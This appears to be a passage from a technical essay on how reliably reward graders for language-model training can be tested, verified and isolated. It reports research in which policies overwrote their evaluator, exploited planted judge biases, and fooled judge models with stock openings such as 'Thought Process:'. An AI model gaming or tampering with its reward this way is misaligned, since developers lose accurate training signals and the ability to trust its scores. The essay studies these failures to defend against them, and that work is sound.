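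École Normale Supérieure puts an analyser's typical false-alarm rate at 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. A program with 100,000 operations would therefore produce at least 10,000 false alarms. Graders are usually much shorter, and one with 50 operations would produce between five and ten, which an engineer can easily read. But a short grader may call a very large library, such as one for symbolic algebra, and the analyser then has to deal with the library too.

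Writing graders in a restricted style can help, but guaranteeing that the grader always finishes is not enough. Rice showed that the question remains undecidable even for primitive recursive functions, which are roughly programs whose loops each have a limit fixed before they start. If the length of the answer is also limited, the question becomes decidable in principle, because a tool could try every answer. But there are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible answers of 100 printable characters, so the tool needs a way to analyze many answers together.

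*Cedar* (2024) describes a language that Amazon designed for rules about who may access what, with features chosen so that a solver can analyse the rules exactly. The solver can prove that two sets of rules allow the same requests, or produce a request on which they differ. A similar small language could probably express a grader that compares numbers or checks a JSON record. It would be much less suitable for a grader that has to run programs or simplify formulas.

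### Random tests and training

Suppose a fault affects one in a million of the starting policy's outputs. The probability that 100,000 random tests all miss it is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

A training run might draw 10 million outputs. The probability that at least one of them hits the fault is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−10) ≈ 0.99995

On average, the run would hit the fault about ten times. This estimate still understates the difference between training and random testing, because it assumes a fixed hit rate. When a hit earns a reward, training makes similar outputs more likely. If the odds of hitting the fault double twenty times, they rise from one in a million to about even.

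Ten scattered hits may not be enough to start this growth. In a group of eight, a hit has an advantage of 2.65 if every other answer fails, but only 0.38 if six of the other seven pass. The hits must also share something that the policy can reproduce. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases planted in a judge model. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

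A test run that finds nothing does put a limit on the failure rate. If N independent tests all pass, the highest rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered, and *Missing data as data* attributes it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 100,000 clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 33,000. A rate just under that would still produce about 300 hits in 10 million training samples. To be equally confident that the expected number of hits is below one, the tester would need 30 million clean tests, three times the number of training samples.

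A bound on the scoring code's failure rate applies only to the source of the tests. Testing on samples from the starting policy bounds the failure rate on that policy's outputs, but each training step replaces the policy with one that favours whatever scored well. Testing with a fuzzer bounds the rate on the fuzzer's inputs, which may be a poor guide to the rate on any policy's outputs. The rate can change greatly from one model to another. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

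Testers can learn more from a sample than how many failures it contains. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability p that each prompt produces a given bad output, even when p is tiny. It converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line forecasts the highest p in a much larger set of prompts. For prompts about dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

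A developer could use this method to estimate how leaky the worst of many thousands of training problems will be. But Jones and colleagues assume that the small and large sets come from the same distribution, so the forecast becomes outdated as the policy changes. Repeating the estimate on saved copies of the policy during training would help.

Fuzzing has its own estimate of what remains undiscovered, which *STADS* (2018) borrows from ecology by treating the paths through a program as species. The usual estimator divides the number of paths seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if no error has appeared, the result is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. The bound holds only if an input that exposes an error counts as a new species. In the sorting grader, 164 steps follow the same path as 163, so the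 estimate could fall almost to zero while the overflow remained.

The most direct response is to search for faults the way training does, using an AI agent that attacks the grader and learns from its scores. This can find faults that random sampling would almost never find, but Rajan's audit showed that the results depend heavily on the attacker.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs an oracle, a way to determine the correct result. Computer scientists call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem.

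Xin's grader that accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference shows why better analysis can't remove this limit. Two people could write this same code, one to grade physical measurements, where the tolerance is reasonable, and the other to grade exact counts, where it is not. A tool that reads only the code receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same verdict and be wrong about one of them. Neither unlimited computing power nor a restricted programming language would help.

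The problem also affects how to read a clean test run. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical trials, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects before trusting a report that there were none. Similarly, a million fuzzing runs that check only for crashes put a bound on how often the code crashes, but not on how often it gives wrong rewards.

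Range rules and metamorphic relations avoid the need for a complete oracle by checking one requirement at a time. A more ambitious solution is to write a second, simpler version of the program and use it as the oracle. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this for Amazon's Cedar language. Its developers modelled the main components in 1,673 lines of Lean, compared with 11,579 lines for the same components in the Rust production code. Every day they run both versions on millions of generated inputs and look for disagreements.

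The model can be so short because it leaves out optimisations and helpful error messages. A fifteen-line grader has little of either, so its model would be nearly as long as the grader and might well repeat its mistakes. The method looks more promising for a grader that handles many notations or has been rewritten for speed.

### Checks that are reliable in one direction

Finding a mistake in an answer is often easier than showing that the answer is right. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes may still fail on another input. Xu and colleagues call such checks one-sided, and measured how strongly a pass indicates that an answer from Qwen3-4B, a small model, is correct.

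| Benchmark | Check | Wrong answers that the check rejects | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| TACO | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Format and range rules | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench | The model checks its own answers | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The tests for CodeContests and TACO reject similar shares of wrong programs, yet a pass on TACO is worth far less. If w is the share of all answers that are wrong, f is the false-positive rate, and the check never rejects a right answer, then

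share of accepted answers that are wrong = wf / (wf + 1 − w)

With f at 10%, this share is 9% when half of the answers are wrong and 66% when 95% of them are.

Xu and colleagues train only on rejected answers. Their method makes each rejected answer less likely, but pushes less hard once the answer is less likely than it was under the original model. It also scales the push by the share of answers in the group that passed, so a group with no passes has no effect.

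On CodeContests, the model whose training ignored passes solved 50.5% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 43.8% after ordinary GRPO and 41.2% before training. With a single attempt, it solved only 26.9%, compared with 37.2% after GRPO and 25.0% before training. Ignoring the passes kept the model's answers varied but lost most of GRPO's improvement in single-attempt accuracy.

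Some graders are more reliable when they accept an answer than when they reject one. Gupta and Joshi report that when a rule-based checker accepts a mathematics answer, the answer is right at least 99% of the time. But in an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Training only on such a grader's rejections would penalize many correct answers, so a developer needs to know which verdict to trust before choosing a method.

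A one-sided guarantee is also easier to verify formally. You can prove that a grader rejects only programs that break a stated requirement without completely defining a correct program, but the requirement itself still has to be right.

### How close a specification has to be

A proof shows that code meets its specification, and the specification may still reward the wrong thing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked how close an imperfect reward, or proxy, has to be to the true one before optimising it is safe. Write J for a policy's average reward. They call the two rewards hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

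J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In other words, a move from π to π′ raises the score and makes the policy worse. A grader with a single false positive is enough to produce such a pair:

| Output | True reward | Grader's reward | Probability under π | Probability under π′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right program | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Wrong program that passes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
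| Wrong program that fails | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The grader's average rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while the true average falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. It considers all stochastic policies, which choose actions with certain probabilities, as language models do. Under these conditions, two rewards are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order.

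The proof relies on the average reward being linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. In the space of these frequencies, policies with equal average reward therefore lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces for the two rewards are not parallel, there is always a direction that increases one reward and decreases the other.

A grader that gives 0 or 1 on a single prompt is unhackable only if it agrees with the truth on every output. This assumes that it accepts some outputs and rejects others, and that some outputs are right and others wrong. A single false negative makes it hackable, as does a single false positive. Considering only policies that already score nearly as well as possible does not help, because the theorem applies to any set of policies that leaves room for small changes in every direction.

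A finite set of policies, by contrast, always allows a useful unhackable proxy. If the only policies were "always give the first output", "always give the second" and "always give the third", the grader in the table would be unhackable, because it never ranks two of these policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A hackable reward need not lead to hacking, because training may never move between the two policies that make it hackable. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so.

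*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, in which reward hacking occurs when optimising a reasonable proxy produces a policy that is worse under the true reward than the policy before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy under its repaired reward does not hack in this sense.

By this standard, the model that learned to write "python" was hacking, because training made it worse. Zhang's models with weak tests were not hacking, and neither was the model that learned to begin with "Certainly", although it ended up far less accurate than a correct grader would have made it. A guarantee of this kind protects what the model could already do, but a faulty grader can still waste much of the training.

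Proof is most useful where nobody disputes the specification. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that Cedar denies every request that no rule permits. The equivalent rule for a grader would be "no tests, no reward". Working on the Cedar model and its proofs exposed four bugs, one of which would have been hard to find by testing.

Cedar's developers did not model its parser, partly because it was unclear what they could prove about it. Tests that print a set of rules and parse the output found 8 of the 21 bugs that testing uncovered. Many language-model graders have also failed at parsing, so proof may be hardest to apply to the part of a grader that needs it most.

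### Verified code and running code

Even if someone proves that a grading function gives the right reward for every output, training uses a number that a computer recorded after running some version of that function. The proof applies to that number only if the computer ran the version that was proved correct, on the inputs the proof assumes, and recorded the result accurately.

Even without interference from a model, a proof about one version of a program may not hold for the version people run. Amazon's proofs concern the Lean version of Cedar, but its customers use the Rust version, and comparing the two exposed ten bugs. A model that can change its surroundings could also engage in reward tampering, which means corrupting the process that produces the reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if the description of the environment's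 state captured the effects of tampering. For a coding agent, that description would have to include files, memory and running processes, which makes a proof far harder.

The practical response is to isolate the grader on a separate machine that receives only text. Submitted programs can run on a third machine that sends back only their output. This setup still assumes that the barriers between the machines hold, but that assumption is much narrower and easier to test than the assumption that nothing in a shared environment has changed.

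A lack of successful hacking early in training is poor evidence that the barriers hold. In experiments by Gupta and Joshi, policies could overwrite their evaluator. Early attempts failed and the policies stopped trying, but they succeeded later, most readily when honest rewards were scarce. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems.

### When the grader is a language model

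A language model acting as a grader performs a finite calculation, so Rice's theorem does not rule out analysing it. The obstacle is the oracle problem. Nobody has a formal definition of a helpful medical answer or a convincing argument, so there is no specification to verify the model's verdicts against.

The ordinary code around the judge model is easier to verify. It builds and sends the prompt, reads the verdict, and handles late or unintelligible replies. A property-based test can check, for instance, that an unreadable verdict never earns full marks. A simple rule can also prevent some of the model's own errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, and most of the false positives were empty answers. Code that rejects empty answers before they reach the model would have blocked those.

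Other triggers are harder to list in advance. Single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" fooled one judge, Llama-3-70B, 80.6% of the time on average. Researchers trained another judge to resist the triggers they had found, which greatly reduced false positives during training. But a new search found triggers that still worked between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

Testing methods that need no complete oracle still apply to the judge. For example, rewording an answer without changing its meaning should leave the score about the same. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained against a model that scored its reasoning steps lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers rephrased its responses. Differential testing is less useful than the number of available judges suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, nine leading models together provided only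 about as much information as two independent votes.
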